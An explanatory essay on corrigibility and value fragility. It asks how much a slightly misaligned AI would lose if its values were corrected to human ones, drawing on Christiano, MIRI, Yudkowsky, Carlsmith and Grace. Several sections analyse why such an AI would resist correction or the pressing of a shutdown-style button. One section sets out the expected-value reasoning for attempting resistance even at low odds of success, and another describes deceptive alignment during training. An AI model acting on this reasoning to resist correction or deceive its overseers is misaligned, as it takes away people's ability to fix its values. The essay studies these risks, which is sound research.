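# Whether a nearly aligned AI would judge a human-aligned future almost as good as its own

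## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Suppose a company builds a very capable AI whose values are almost what it intended. Like its makers, the AI cares about human welfare and the survival of wild nature, but it gives nature slightly more weight than they do. The makers notice the difference and decide to correct it, and the AI learns of their decision. After the correction, the AI will help bring about the future that people prefer, which has somewhat less wilderness than the one it would have chosen. By the AI's current values, that is a loss, and AI safety researchers disagree about how large it is.

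Some think that in a human-aligned future the AI would lose nearly everything it values, because slightly different values lead to very different worlds when pursued with enough power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, made the best-known argument of this kind. Others think a small difference in values will usually mean a small loss. A third view is that even a small loss can be reason enough for an AI to resist, so knowing the size of the loss is less useful than one might hope. The dispute matters to anyone who expects to get an AI's values right by correcting them repeatedly, because the AI might interfere with the corrections.

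### Where the question comes from

The question grew out of work on "corrigibility", which *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes as an AI's willingness to let its creator modify its preferences. Developers who doubt that they specified those preferences correctly will want to be able to correct them.

Paul Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, uses the word more broadly, for an AI that helps people find out whether they built the right AI, fix their mistakes, stay informed and remain in control. He hopes that such an AI can start out imperfect. An ordinary agent prefers to build successors that share its own preferences, so a mistake in those preferences persists from one generation to the next. A corrigible agent prefers successors that share its overseer's preferences. It may know those preferences only roughly, but it knows that the overseer would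 want that approximation improved. Many slightly wrong starting points therefore lead towards the same good outcome, and Christiano calls the region containing them a "broad basin of attraction". Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (CAST), base a design on a similar idea, giving an AI the one overriding objective of empowering designated people to guide, correct and control it.

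Jeremy Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, quotes both Christiano and Harms and argues that the picture hides the hard part. He compares the developer to a shipbuilder who can test only on a lake but must promise a ship that will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The builder can find and fix leaks and drag on the lake, but most of the work is predicting how the ocean differs, which requires theory. The storm corresponds to the AI's situation after it has helped to run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. Developers can train away every fault they see before then, but they cannot tell whether the training removed the cause or only taught the AI to pass the test. On Gillen's account, the AI cannot help them much, because it too is guessing about what it will want under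 conditions it has not met.

A reader asked Gillen why there could be no middle stage in which the AI begins to run into a fault and reports it. Gillen granted that this could happen where the change is gradual, though he expects many such realisations to come all at once. He considers the method "near guaranteed to fail" because of his attempts to list faults that testing would miss, but he admits that a person who sets out to find such faults may overestimate the danger. Christiano had also acknowledged part of the problem, writing that some small changes to a mind would undoubtedly throw it off course and that the task is to build AIs whose likely errors are recoverable.

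Gillen's criticism is about whether people would find the errors. An older objection is that an AI with goals of its own will protect them, errors included. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which proposed corrigibility as a research problem in 2014, makes this objection in the online resources to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025) reproduces part of those resources. If you were offered a pill that would make you want to murder people, you would refuse it because you object to murder now, even though you would have no complaint after taking it. Similarly, an AI that wants as many titanium cubes as possible has a reason to keep wanting them, since the world will then contain more of them. This is true even if the AI has no special attachment to its own goals. The AI with the extra weight on nature is in the same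 position. Its makers regard the weight as a mistake, but the AI's own values give it a reason to keep it.

MIRI's researchers studied a very simple version of the problem, in which a button switches an AI from one utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by how much the AI wants them) to another. If the AI learns about the button while it still runs on the first function, it will try to keep people from pressing it, because the future scores higher on that function if nobody does. If the AI instead has a single combined function, which equals the first function when nobody has pressed the button and the second when somebody has, it has a reason to cause or prevent the press, depending on which function is easier to score well on. MIRI held workshops on the problem with mathematicians, but says nobody came up with a really good idea. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026), a paper at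 the machine-learning conference ICML, starts from the same difficulty, that many partially learned goals give an AI an incentive to avoid further updates, but proposes a way to construct a corrigible version of nearly any goal.

The hope and the objection are partly about different AIs. Christiano's AI accepts correction because it acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, and the overseer prefers that it accept correction. He is not similarly optimistic about an AI that cooperates only because it shares the overseer's long-term values, and warns that "a slight divergence in values" would be enough to make it an adversary. The AI in the opening example is of this second kind, unless the human values it has picked up include a wish to remain correctable. Whether Christiano's warning holds for it depends in part on how much it would lose if the future were aligned with human values instead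 of its own.

### Two futures and two losses

Let U be the function that scores futures by human values, and V the function that scores them by the AI's values. Of all the futures that somebody could actually bring about, call the one that scores highest on U the human-aligned future, H, and the one that scores highest on V the AI's own future, A. Then there are two losses:

- The AI's loss is V(A) − V(H), which is how much worse the human-aligned future is than the AI's own, by the AI's values.
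- The human loss is U(H) − U(A), which is how much worse the AI's future is than the human-aligned one, by human values.

Neither loss can be negative, since A is by definition the best future according to V and H is the best according to U. Both losses are zero if the same future ranks highest on both functions.

To put invented numbers on the opening example, suppose that only four futures are possible. Each has two scores from 0 to 100, one for how well it goes for people and one for how well it goes for wild nature. Humans give the score for people a weight of 0.70 and the score for nature 0.30, while the AI gives them 0.65 and 0.35.

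| Future | People | Nature | U | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities nearly everywhere | 100 | 20 | 76 | 72 |
| Cities with large reserves | 90 | 60 | 81 | 79.5 |
| Half the land left wild | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Wilderness with few people | 60 | 100 | 72 | 74 |

The human-aligned future is the one with large reserves, and the AI's own future leaves half the land wild. The AI's loss is small, at 80 − 79.5 = 0.5, and the human loss is 81 − 80 = 1. But the table lists only four familiar futures, which leaves out the cases people argue about. A very powerful AI would choose from an enormous range of futures, some unlike any in the table, and the best future on V might then differ greatly from the best on U.

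The definitions also simplify by assuming that correction leads to the best possible future by human values, and that an uncorrected AI would achieve the best possible future by its own. In practice, people might fall well short of H, and an AI that resisted correction might never reach A.

### Choosing a zero and a unit

The AI's loss of 0.5 in the example can't be interpreted on its own, because a utility function has no natural scale. If V represents an agent's preferences, then so does aV + b for any positive number a and any number b. Multiplying every V-score by a thousand would make the AI's loss 500 without changing anything about the AI. Ratios of raw scores also depend on the scale, as they do with temperature. For example, 20 degrees Celsius looks like twice 10 degrees, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50. To say that H is "almost as good" as A, we have to specify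 what counts as zero and what counts as one full unit.

The share lost does both. Pick a baseline future B, such as an empty universe, and divide the loss by the distance from the baseline to the party's best future:

AI's share lost = (V(A) − V(H)) / (V(A) − V(B))

The human share lost is (U(H) − U(A)) / (U(H) − U(B)). Rescaling V to aV + b doesn't change the AI's share lost, because a cancels and b drops out. In the four-future example, an empty universe scores 0 on both functions, so the AI's share lost is about 0.6% and the human share lost is about 1.2%.

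Suppose an AI gives A a score of 100 and H a score of 99. If it gives an empty universe 0, being corrected loses it 1% of A's advantage over an empty universe. If it gives an empty universe 98, being corrected loses it half of that advantage, because A is two points better than an empty universe and H is only one point better. The first AI cares mostly about things that somebody has to create. The second might care mostly about the absence of suffering, which an empty universe already provides. We cannot tell which of these AIs we have from the scores of 100 and 99 alone.

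If the AI ranks gambles by their expected score, the share lost is also the largest risk of ending with the baseline, B, that it would accept to get A instead of H. Suppose it can have either H for certain or a gamble that yields B with probability s and A otherwise. The gamble is worth V(A) − s(V(A) − V(B)), which equals V(H) exactly when s is the share lost. So an AI that would lose 1% would accept up to a 1% chance of B, and an AI that would lose half would accept up to a 50% chance.

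The right baseline depends on the question. An empty universe is a natural baseline for asking how much of everything worth having the AI would forgo. For asking whether an AI would gamble on resistance, the baseline should be whatever would happen to the AI and the world if the resistance failed. The share forgone exceeds 100% when the AI ranks the human-aligned future below the baseline, for instance because people would fill the universe with something the AI regards as bad.

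A single function can be rescaled freely, but when two functions are added or compared, their relative scale affects the result. MIRI's online resources give an example from the button problem. Since scale is arbitrary, one might rescale the two functions so that the AI expects the same score from each and has no reason to care about the button. This works only until the AI suffers a setback on the first function, which makes the second look better and gives the AI a reason to get the button pressed. Comparing the human loss with the AI's loss raises a similar difficulty, because U-points and V-points are different units and nobody can subtract one from the other. The shares can be compared if both use the same baseline. Even then, equal shares mean only that each party gives up the same fraction of its own range, not that the two losses matter equally.

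### Different values and different reflection

An agent's values on reflection are those it would hold after as much consistent thought, and with as much information, as it would endorse. People who say that an AI's values are slightly off may mean that its values on reflection differ slightly from human ones, or that its mind differs slightly from a human mind now, before either has finished thinking about what to value.

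Value fragility is the claim that a future optimized intensely for one set of values will score low on a slightly different set. A second claim is that minds with slightly different preferences and convictions will still have at least somewhat different values after they have thought everything through. Each claim can be true without the other. Perhaps a wide range of minds would reach the same values on reflection, even though any two value systems that did differ would lead to wildly different worlds. In that case, the AI with the extra weight on nature might drop it on reflection. V would then equal U, and the AI's loss would be zero, however fragile value is. Or perhaps the AI and its makers would keep their different weights after a thousand years of thought, but their favourite futures would still look much alike, as they do in the table. If both claims are true, the problem extends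 to humans too, since no two people have quite the same psychology, and each would find little to like in the other's ideal future.

The basin of attraction is harder to rely on once we consider reflection. Wei Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, points out that overseers may hold a distorted version of their true values, for example by giving too much weight to a contemporary ideology or avoiding arguments against their moral beliefs. A corrigible AI would serve those distorted preferences faithfully. Dai argues that concluding the result is safe seems to require a second basin, around human values themselves, in which people and AI together drift towards the right values from a wrong start. That basin, if it exists, should also help an AI that aims at human values directly, which would reduce corrigibility's advantage. Dai left open whether the basin exists,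 and one commenter guessed that it is very thin in some directions and very thick in others.

An AI might act before it finishes reflecting. It might fill the world with paperclips although, given time to think, it would have chosen staples, and the result would be no better for people. V therefore has to stand for the values the AI would in fact pursue, which are its values on reflection only if it gets that far. MIRI's resources suggest that an AI whose preferences are still evolving will want them to evolve in its own way, and will not want people to replace its way of weighing arguments with theirs. Such an AI could object to a correction that gave it human values sooner, even if it expected, correctly, to reach those values by itself and agree with its makers about the wilderness.

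## The case that the AI would lose almost everything

The argument that an AI would find a human-aligned future nearly worthless began as an argument about what people would lose. In his January 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky claimed that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail, along with the "metamorals" by which people revise those morals. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, later asked what the same reasoning implies about how an AI would value a future that people control.

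### Three minds with one value missing

Yudkowsky would welcome a galaxy of beings who look nothing like people, trade goods we can't imagine, and lead lives we could never understand. He thinks the future will look like that if things go well. If human values aren't passed on intact, he expects something dull instead, such as a universe of paperclips. To show how little has to go wrong, he imagines three minds with values very close to ours.

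One of these minds has nearly all of human morality but no boredom, which Yudkowsky uses to mean our wish not to repeat the same thing over and over. It finds one excellent experience and replays it everywhere it can reach until the end of time. Another mind knows which feelings people enjoy most, but not that those feelings are supposed to be about something. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. In effect it has become what philosophers call an experience machine, a device that produces the feeling of living a good life in someone who isn't living one. The remaining mind values everything that people value except conscious experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody consciously enjoys them. Yudkowsky admits he doesn't quite know whether such a mind is possible, because consciousness still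 confuses him.

He concludes that value is fragile as well as complicated, because losing any one of several dimensions of human value would leave the future worthless. Not every loss would be fatal, he writes, but "more than one possible 'single blow' will do so". He doesn't estimate what fraction of errors would be fatal. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of his list of human qualities, and says that losing any one of them would cost most of the expected value of the future. But he adds that if an alien species had evolved just these few, we might want to be friends with it. That suggests an AI could differ from us in many ways and still produce a future we would like, provided it kept the qualities that matter most.

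Yudkowsky argues that even a very intelligent mind could replay one experience forever and see no reason to stop. In his view, we call this pointless because of values that exist in our brains, and a mind without those values has no reason to object. On his account, good things come about because somebody who values them acts to create them, so once nobody values novelty for its own sake, nobody has a reason to bring it back.

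Yudkowsky also argues that a successful mind need not develop human-like boredom. Such a mind has to explore to find better ways of doing things, but he thinks most would explore only as long as the search was worthwhile, then stick with the best option they had found. Humans get bored and want a steady trickle of novelty even when the old option is still the best. Some readers disagreed in a LessWrong comment thread that opens with the question *What is human morals and metamorals?*. One suggested that a mind that explores forever might evolve more easily than one that explores for a while and stops. Another asked how a paperclip maximizer could be dull if it had mastered nanotechnology, spaceflight and the dismantling of planets. But a paperclip maximizer would want those technologies only for making paperclips, so it would have no reason to continue its research once further discoveries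 stopped yielding more of them.

The economist Robin Hanson wrote in the same thread that he had read all of Yudkowsky's posts and still rejected the "grand conclusion". He asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky replied that evolution's path looks lucky to us because we judge it by the values it gave us. An alien or an AI could regard its own origins as equally fortunate.

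In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky mostly just states his conclusion, and says that a proper defence would draw on three quarters of his posts for the blog Overcoming Bias. His three minds also each lack a whole component of human value. The researcher Katja Grace objects that these are very specific ways of being slightly different. The AI with the extra weight on nature lacks no component, so the argument applies to it only if it also covers small distortions. Yudkowsky has suggested that it does. Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), quotes Yudkowsky's remark that if you began to mutate an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, the value of what an AI created from it would fall off rapidly.

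### Why strong optimization pulls similar values apart

Carlsmith has seen no closer thing to a formal argument for this than "extremal Goodhart", a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people optimize for it. In extremal Goodhart, two measures agree closely over a range of ordinary cases. A strong optimizer searches far beyond that range, and the option that scores highest on one measure is probably outside it, where the two measures may be only weakly related.

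Suppose there are a thousand ordinary futures, all fairly similar to the world we know, and U and V differ by at most one point on each. If people pick the best of these by U, the AI loses at most two points on V. The future they pick scores at least as high on U as the AI's favourite, and switching from U to V changes each score by at most one point.

Now suppose there are also a billion exotic futures, in which matter is arranged in ways nobody has ever seen. Suppose U and V are unrelated across these, and that on each function one exotic future in a million beats every ordinary one. About a thousand exotic futures then beat all the ordinary ones on U, so the human-aligned future will be exotic. Because U and V are unrelated here, its V-score is a random draw from the billion. It has a one-in-a-million chance of beating every ordinary future on V, and its expected V-score is the average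 for exotic futures. If the AI regards most exotic futures as no better than an empty universe, its share lost is close to 100%.

Carlsmith draws the same conclusion without the numbers. Where the correlation has broken down, you can't infer anything about a future's score on one function from knowing that it is the best possible on the other, so you should expect the score of a random point in the space. Someone who finds a random arrangement of matter boring should expect that score to be low. Carlsmith calls his statement of the argument imprecise and says it isn't an airtight case that a utility function has to be exactly right. Someone would still have to explain when and why the correlation breaks down.

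An imperfect correlation does much less damage if it holds everywhere. Suppose that U and V have a joint normal distribution across a billion futures, with a correlation of 0.9 throughout. The best of a billion draws lies about six standard deviations above the average, so V(A) is about 6. The future with the highest U-score has an expected V-score of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. If the baseline is the average future, the AI's share lost is (6 − 5.4) / 6, or 10%. Adding more futures raises both scores but leaves the share at 10%. A harder search therefore makes the loss nearly total only if it reaches a region where U and V are no longer correlated.

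There is some reason to expect such a region, because ordinary cases may be the only thing that made the two functions similar. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who says people with different moral theories agree so often because all the theories have to fit the same familiar judgements, such as that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad. Taken to extremes, the theories recommend very different things. In Alexander's examples, a utilitarian fills the universe with rats on heroin, and a religious moralist puts everyone in giant cubes of semiprecious stone to sing songs of praise. He compares the theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a stretch of track and then go to opposite ends of the map.

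Carlsmith also quotes a related point from Yudkowsky about AI training. An AI with a false belief can learn from its failed predictions, but nothing in the world will correct values that match the intended ones on every test case and differ elsewhere. An AI could therefore pass every test because U and V agree on the tests, yet have no tendency to agree with us about the futures that only a superintelligence could create.

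It is much less clear how extreme the optimization has to be. Carlsmith worries that the usual example of paperclips biases people towards thinking that human values are fragile, because paperclips are so far from those values that even a mild effort to make them yields little that people want. He suggests thinking instead of an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly skewed ideas of what those words mean. Such an AI might behave much like one with the right ideas until it had enormous power, and perhaps even then.

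### The argument from the AI's side

In a separate essay from 2024, Carlsmith pointed out that fragility could affect how an AI feels about a world that humans control, as well as how humans feel about a world that an AI controls. With the steps written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. The AI's values differ slightly from human values.
2. Being slightly different is a symmetric relation, so human values also differ slightly from the AI's.
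3. Fragility holds for value systems in general, and not only for human ones.
4. People with the help of powerful AI would optimize the future intensely for human values.
5. Therefore, the AI would find the human-aligned future nearly worthless.

If this is right, V(H) is barely above the baseline and the AI's share lost is close to 100%. Carlsmith writes that paperclip maximizers don't care much for human flourishing, just as humans don't care for paperclips. The argument is that humans and a nearly aligned AI would be similarly indifferent to what the other values.

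Carlsmith defends some of these steps and only supposes others. He supposes that the AI's values end up slightly different because that is the case he wants to examine. He also assumes without argument that being slightly different is symmetric, and notes that fragility would then apply in both directions. But even if closeness between values is symmetric, his own examples show that each side needn't lose the same amount under the other's values. An agent that wants at least one paperclip to exist would be perfectly happy with a paperclip maximizer's universe, while the maximizer would get almost nothing from a universe with a single paperclip.

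He argues that if human values are fragile, other values should be too. The extremal Goodhart argument requires only two functions that agree in a limited range and an optimizer that leaves that range, so without further assumptions it applies equally when the AI judges the result. But he leaves open whether the fragility claim is true. He says we can't tell from Yudkowsky's examples or the abstract argument when to expect fragility, and he would like someone to study the question more rigorously. He also thinks some values are not fragile. People who care mainly about preventing suffering, for instance, would be comparatively happy with a universe of paperclips or rocks.

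Carlsmith partly defends the assumption that humans would optimize intensely. On the usual view, a superintelligence pursues any goal intensely because it is so capable, and people with superintelligent help would be just as capable. He expects some resistance to the idea that they would choose a less optimized future, since "less optimized" sounds like another word for "worse". But he treats it as an open empirical question whether people would push their values to such extremes, and whether the same would happen if many groups shared power. A commenter in the *What is human morals and metamorals?* thread had raised the point about shared power in 2009, arguing that only an agent with an overwhelming and lasting advantage could optimize a single function relentlessly. Carlsmith responds to hopes about shared power by asking how much better it would be to have staple maximizers and thumbtack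 maximizers trading with each other than to have paperclips alone. An AI could ask the same about a future divided among many different human groups.

For the argument to predict what an AI will do, the AI must also believe that the human-aligned future would be nearly worthless to it. Carlsmith finds it somewhat strange to imagine AI systems thinking in these philosophical terms, but says that if fragility is true, a smart enough AI should recognise it.

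Similar values can lead to very different futures without either side losing much. For the AI that gives nature slightly more weight, suppose each unit of matter can become either city, which is worth one point for people, or wilderness, which is worth two points for nature. Humans, with weights of 0.70 for people and 0.30 for nature, value a unit of city at 0.70 and a unit of wilderness at 0.60, so they would build cities everywhere. The AI, with weights of 0.65 and 0.35, values a unit of city at 0.65 and a unit of wilderness at 0.70, so it would create only wilderness. With an empty universe as the baseline, the AI's share lost in the human future is only 0.05 / 0.70, or about 7%, and the human share lost in the AI's future is about 14%.

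The AI would lose nearly everything only if its values differed from human values in another way. Perhaps it doesn't value human welfare itself, but something that always accompanied human welfare in its training. Real people would produce some of this in a human-aligned future, but the same resources might produce far more of it without people. If a unit of matter yields a thousand times as much that way, and the AI values outcomes in proportion to the amount, then a human-aligned future would lose 99.9% of the value the AI could have had. This could happen even though nobody could have distinguished its values from human ones during training.

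An AI in this position would have a strong motive to resist correction. If it would lose 99% and ranks gambles by their expected score, it would resist even with only slightly more than a 1% chance of success, assuming that failure left it with the baseline. For Carlsmith, fragility therefore matters most when taking over would be difficult, because an AI that could take over almost without risk might be tempted by a much smaller gain. He describes the result as a battle for the future, in which each side expects the other's victory to destroy roughly everything it cares about.

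Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that even if only a narrow range of futures captures most of the achievable value, the expected value of the future need not be close to zero. People might reach that range by aiming at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because people set out to design them. This is less reassuring for the AI, because people pursuing their own values would be aiming at H. They would get close to A only by luck or if they cared about the AI's values too.

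### The same argument between people

If fragility holds for value systems in general, it should hold for yours and mine. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks whether most people are "paperclippers" to each other, meaning that each would find the other's ideal future about as valuable as a universe of paperclips.

He observes that some people hold the values in Yudkowsky's examples. Several of his friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss or with experience machines, and if they still felt that way after reflection, their ideal futures would be nearly worthless by Yudkowsky's standard. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, tend to think in similar ways to negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, and the two groups even read the same blogs. Given unlimited power, though, classical utilitarians would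 fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would prefer it empty. Classical utilitarians might also disagree among themselves about which kind of pleasure is best. Selfish people can want different futures even without holding different moral theories, because each wants good things for themselves.

One reply is that people would converge on similar values if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He also notes that a common explanation of why AIs will end up with the wrong goals seems to apply to people. Nate Soares, a researcher at MIRI, expects the first AI minds to be messy tangles whose final goals depend on exactly how they resolve their internal conflicts, but human minds are like that too. Taken to the extreme, this reasoning implies that you couldn't trust anyone else with the future, or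 even your later self, since reading a book or falling in love might change your values slightly.

Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks a great many people would create a much better future than one full of paperclips, and that much of the trouble comes from imagining anyone with complete control of the future. He also suggests that if extremal Goodhart doesn't make other people's ideal futures worthless to us, that may be evidence about how strongly it applies to different sorts of AI. He wouldn't be surprised if the futures that other people would choose after reflection were pretty great, but he describes imagining them as a hazy exercise, so this is weak evidence against fragility.

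Readers have noticed the problem since 2009. One commenter in the *What is human morals and metamorals?* thread complained that Yudkowsky relied heavily on the psychological unity of humankind. A future built from a weighted mixture of everyone's morality might horrify this commenter, though it would still be better than a galaxy of paperclips. Another reader replied that the horror might not last, and that one person isn't competent to judge the whole future.

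Carlsmith's essay drew more divided reactions. *Deep Atheism, Existential Optimism, and the Fork in the Fragility of Value*, a set of personal notes, reads it as pushing the logic of fragility towards absurdity, and says that Carlsmith finds the result uncomfortable but doesn't fully resolve it. The essay also prompted a long discussion on LessWrong, where some readers accepted the conclusion. One said that giving part of the future to the values an average human would hold on reflection was worth about as much to them as giving it to a paperclip maximizer, namely nothing. Another counted almost everybody, including themselves, as a paperclipper. One reader wouldn't trust even their present self with unlimited power, and thought they could work out how to use it safely only with other people of roughly equal power.

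Other readers thought the conclusion showed that the argument was flawed. One agreed that people's values differ even after reflection, but said the argument seemed to imply that ordinary population growth is bad for everyone already alive, because it adds people with other values. This reader thought population growth was good for existing people, since it brings innovation and trade, so the argument needed revision. Another replied that Carlsmith was asking about a single person with the power to rearrange galaxies, which is nothing like ordinary life. The reply seems right, because we can benefit from living beside people whose ideal futures we would hate, as long as none of them can impose one.

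Another response kept the argument for AIs but exempted people from it. One reader suggested that people's moral theories mostly rationalise instincts they share. Someone who gained great power might revise their theory when it clashed with those instincts, and end up closer to everyone else than the theory suggested. An AI that lacked those instincts would have nothing similar to bring it closer to people.

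Two other comments in the LessWrong discussion questioned whether similar values are needed at all. One imagined a world where everyone wants plenty of tasty food and nobody cares whether others starve. Each person's ideal future is worthless to everyone else, but they can all agree to build an AI that feeds everyone. A person's values don't have to be in control, as long as somebody includes them. The other comment observed that part of what I want may be for you to get what you want. My values would then contain a pointer to yours, so the two couldn't diverge completely at the extremes. The commenter thought it plausible, though not obvious, that the right person's values would keep such pointers after reflection.

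The AI could lose less if either its values or people's values included a pointer to what the other wants. If the AI cares about people getting what they want, a human-aligned future gives it part of what it values. People who care about the AI getting what it wants have a reason to include some of that in the future they choose.

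## The case that the AI would lose little

Katja Grace has argued since 2019 that nobody has shown that small errors in an AI's values would be disastrous. Her *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) lists the gaps she sees in the usual argument for expecting an existential catastrophe from AI. She grants that people may never align an AI perfectly, but argues that this isn't enough to predict doom, because they may only have to get close, and nobody knows how close. Like Yudkowsky, she asks what people would lose, and some of her arguments apply better than others to what the AI would lose.

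### Human values as a region

People would probably still disagree somewhat after reflecting for as long as they liked. Grace concludes that human values occupy a region in the space of possible values. If an AI's values fell inside that region, letting it decide the long-run future would be no worse for you, on average, than letting other people decide. Even one person might reach different values depending on accidents during reflection, so a slightly misaligned AI could have exactly the values you would have reached if those accidents had gone differently.

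Grace describes a larger region around this one, of values that incentives can keep in line with other people's. Even particularly evil people mostly don't do very objectionable things, because it isn't in their interest. She expects this outer region to be smaller for more capable agents, such as advanced AIs, but still of some size.

When you compare a future that the AI decides with one that other people decide, you don't get your own way in either. The AI, however, compares a future that people decide with one that it decides itself, so showing that it would lose little requires a stronger claim, that agents in the region would find each other's ideal futures good. Grace thinks this may be true. In one scenario she sketches, a large area around her own values is also pretty good by her standards, and an AI whose values fall there creates a world about as good as the best possible utopia.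 If the same holds around the AI's values, it would rate a human-aligned future about as highly as its own.

Grace also says her comparison fails for someone who thinks a future based on their own values would be vastly better than one based on anybody else's, and who expects to control a small part of the future if people stay in charge. This person would lose a great deal if an AI took everything, even if its values were as human as their neighbour's. She finds it far from obvious that these conditions hold, and says that anyone who thinks they do should worry about more general problems than AI.

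Her point about a single person's reflection applies more directly to an AI. An AI that hasn't finished reflecting doesn't know exactly which values it will end up with. If its possible endpoints vary as widely as a person's, human values may be among them, in which case a correction would give it values it could have reached anyway. It might still lose something, but about as much as it already risks losing through chance in its own reflection.

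### Slight errors and missing values

Grace objects that Yudkowsky's three minds show only that value doesn't survive having components "moved to zero", which is little evidence about smaller errors. By the same reasoning, human faces are fragile, because a face without a nose doesn't look typical. Yet AI systems that learn from photographs don't leave out noses. Grace shows eight computer-generated portraits from a website, which she didn't select for quality. She remembers one face made of neon green goo, but says that almost none of the faces on the site are blatantly odd.

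Grace suggests that an adult writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. She guesses that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009, and that people kept the conclusion after machine learning had changed the plan. If an AI learned her values as well as current systems learn faces, she thinks it might well carry them out better than she does.

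If she is right about the errors, the AI and its makers value the same things in slightly different proportions. People who pursue their own values will then also produce what the AI values, though perhaps not in the proportions it would have chosen.

Grace calls the distance between an AI's values and human values d. A finite number of training examples will leave some error, but more data makes d smaller. People also learn many of their values from examples, so she expects the differences among people to be similar in size to d. Her main exception is an AI that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended values until it is free to pursue its own, which could be almost anything. Such an AI isn't nearly aligned, however well it behaves in training, and it might lose nearly everything in a human-aligned future.

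She also says she doesn't know how to describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic. She asks whether people have in mind an AI with a slightly different concept of justice, or one that values satisfaction a little more relative to joy, and whether that would really be a moral disaster across the cosmos. The AI's loss seems small too. If it cares slightly more about satisfaction, and people create a future with slightly more joy, it gets most of what it wants.

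In her remaining candidate, which is more troubling, an AI might notice how much people leave alone, infer that they want the world to stay much as it is, and crush any effort to improve things. A human-aligned future full of change could be nearly worthless to that AI. The mistake might look small during training, when it would rarely affect what the AI did, but it concerns what people want, not just how much they want it. Grace allows for such cases in a footnote, where she says the safe distance could differ by direction and could theoretically be zero in some. She claims only that the safe area is larger than a point.

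### A limit on the loss

When U and V differed by at most one point on each of a thousand ordinary futures, the AI could lose at most two points. The same reasoning works for any number of futures. Suppose that U and V never differ by more than e points on any future that somebody could bring about, however exotic. Then:

1. V(H) ≥ U(H) − e, because the two functions differ by at most e on H.
2. U(H) ≥ U(A), because H is the best future by human values.
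3. U(A) ≥ V(A) − e, because the two functions differ by at most e on A.

Together these give V(H) ≥ V(A) − 2e, so the AI's loss is at most 2e.

Swapping the two functions proves the same bound for the human loss. The sum of the two losses can't exceed 2e either, because it equals V(A) − V(H) + U(H) − U(A), or (V(A) − U(A)) + (U(H) − V(H)), and neither bracket can be larger than e. So if the AI loses the full 2e, people lose nothing.

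More powerful optimization doesn't weaken this limit. Searching a billion futures may lead people to a very strange H, but the AI's score for it will still be within e of theirs. Extremal Goodhart requires futures on which U and V disagree greatly, and the assumption rules those out. The rearranged sum also shows that only disagreements about H and A contribute to the losses, so U and V could differ wildly on futures that neither party would choose without adding to them. But nobody knows in advance which futures those are, so a guarantee has to cover all futures. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that measuring only how often two functions disagree doesn't provide such a guarantee, because the AI may choose the one state it scores wrongly.

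The limit is in points, so a small e can still allow a large share to be lost if A is only a few points above the baseline. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, give an extreme example from reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns from numerical rewards. A reward function multiplied by a tiny number is almost identical in points to the same function with every sign reversed, but the two rank every course of action in opposite orders. To avoid this problem, Skalse and colleagues put reward functions on a common scale before they measure the distance between them. They prove that a small distance limits how much an agent that optimizes one function can lose as measured by the other. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) contains an earlier limit of this kind, for an agent that does whatever is best by the wrong function.

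For the AI with the extra weight on nature, U and V differ on any future by 0.05 times the gap between the score for people and the score for nature. Both scores run from 0 to 100, so e is 5 and the AI can lose at most 10 points. It lost 0.5 in the table of four futures. Adding exotic futures could increase that loss, but not beyond the 10-point limit.

This calculation assumes that the scores have a maximum. If a future could contain unlimited good for people and for nature, the AI's loss in points would have no limit, but the share it lost still would. This holds if an empty universe scores zero on both counts and no future scores lower. The AI gives people 0.65 / 0.70, or about 93%, of the weight that humans give them, and it gives nature more weight than humans do. V(H) is therefore at least 93% of U(H), which is at least as high as U(A). Humans give nature 0.30 / 0.35, or about 86%,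 of the weight that the AI gives it, and they give people more, so U(A) is at least 86% of V(A). Multiplying the two percentages, V(H) is at least about 80% of V(A), so the AI would lose at most about 20%, regardless of the size of the universe or which futures are possible.

The same calculation shows why a missing value is more serious than a changed weight. A slight shift in every weight always leaves the AI most of what it could have had. But if the AI gave nature no weight, V(H) could be close to zero however high U(H) was, because people might choose a future whose value to them lay almost entirely in its wilderness. The limit on the AI's loss would also disappear if the AI valued something that people gave no weight.

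### Small losses and opposite futures

The losses are often much smaller than these limits allow. Let x be some feature of the future, such as how fast society changes, measured from the level people like best. Suppose U = 1 − x² and V = 1 − (x − d)², where d is now the distance between the AI's favourite level and the human one. People choose x = 0, which gives V = 1 − d², so the AI loses d² compared with its own choice of x = d. People would lose the same amount if the AI chose. If d = 0.1, the loss is 0.01 in either case, which is 1% of the value of the loser's favourite future if an empty universe scores zero on both functions.

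Between x = −1 and x = 1, U and V differ by as much as 0.21 in this example, so the 2e limit on the loss is 0.42. The actual loss is about a fortieth of that because a smooth function is nearly flat close to its peak, just as a bath one degree warmer than you like is still almost perfect. Halving the shift cuts the loss to a quarter, while a shift of 0.5 raises it to 25%.

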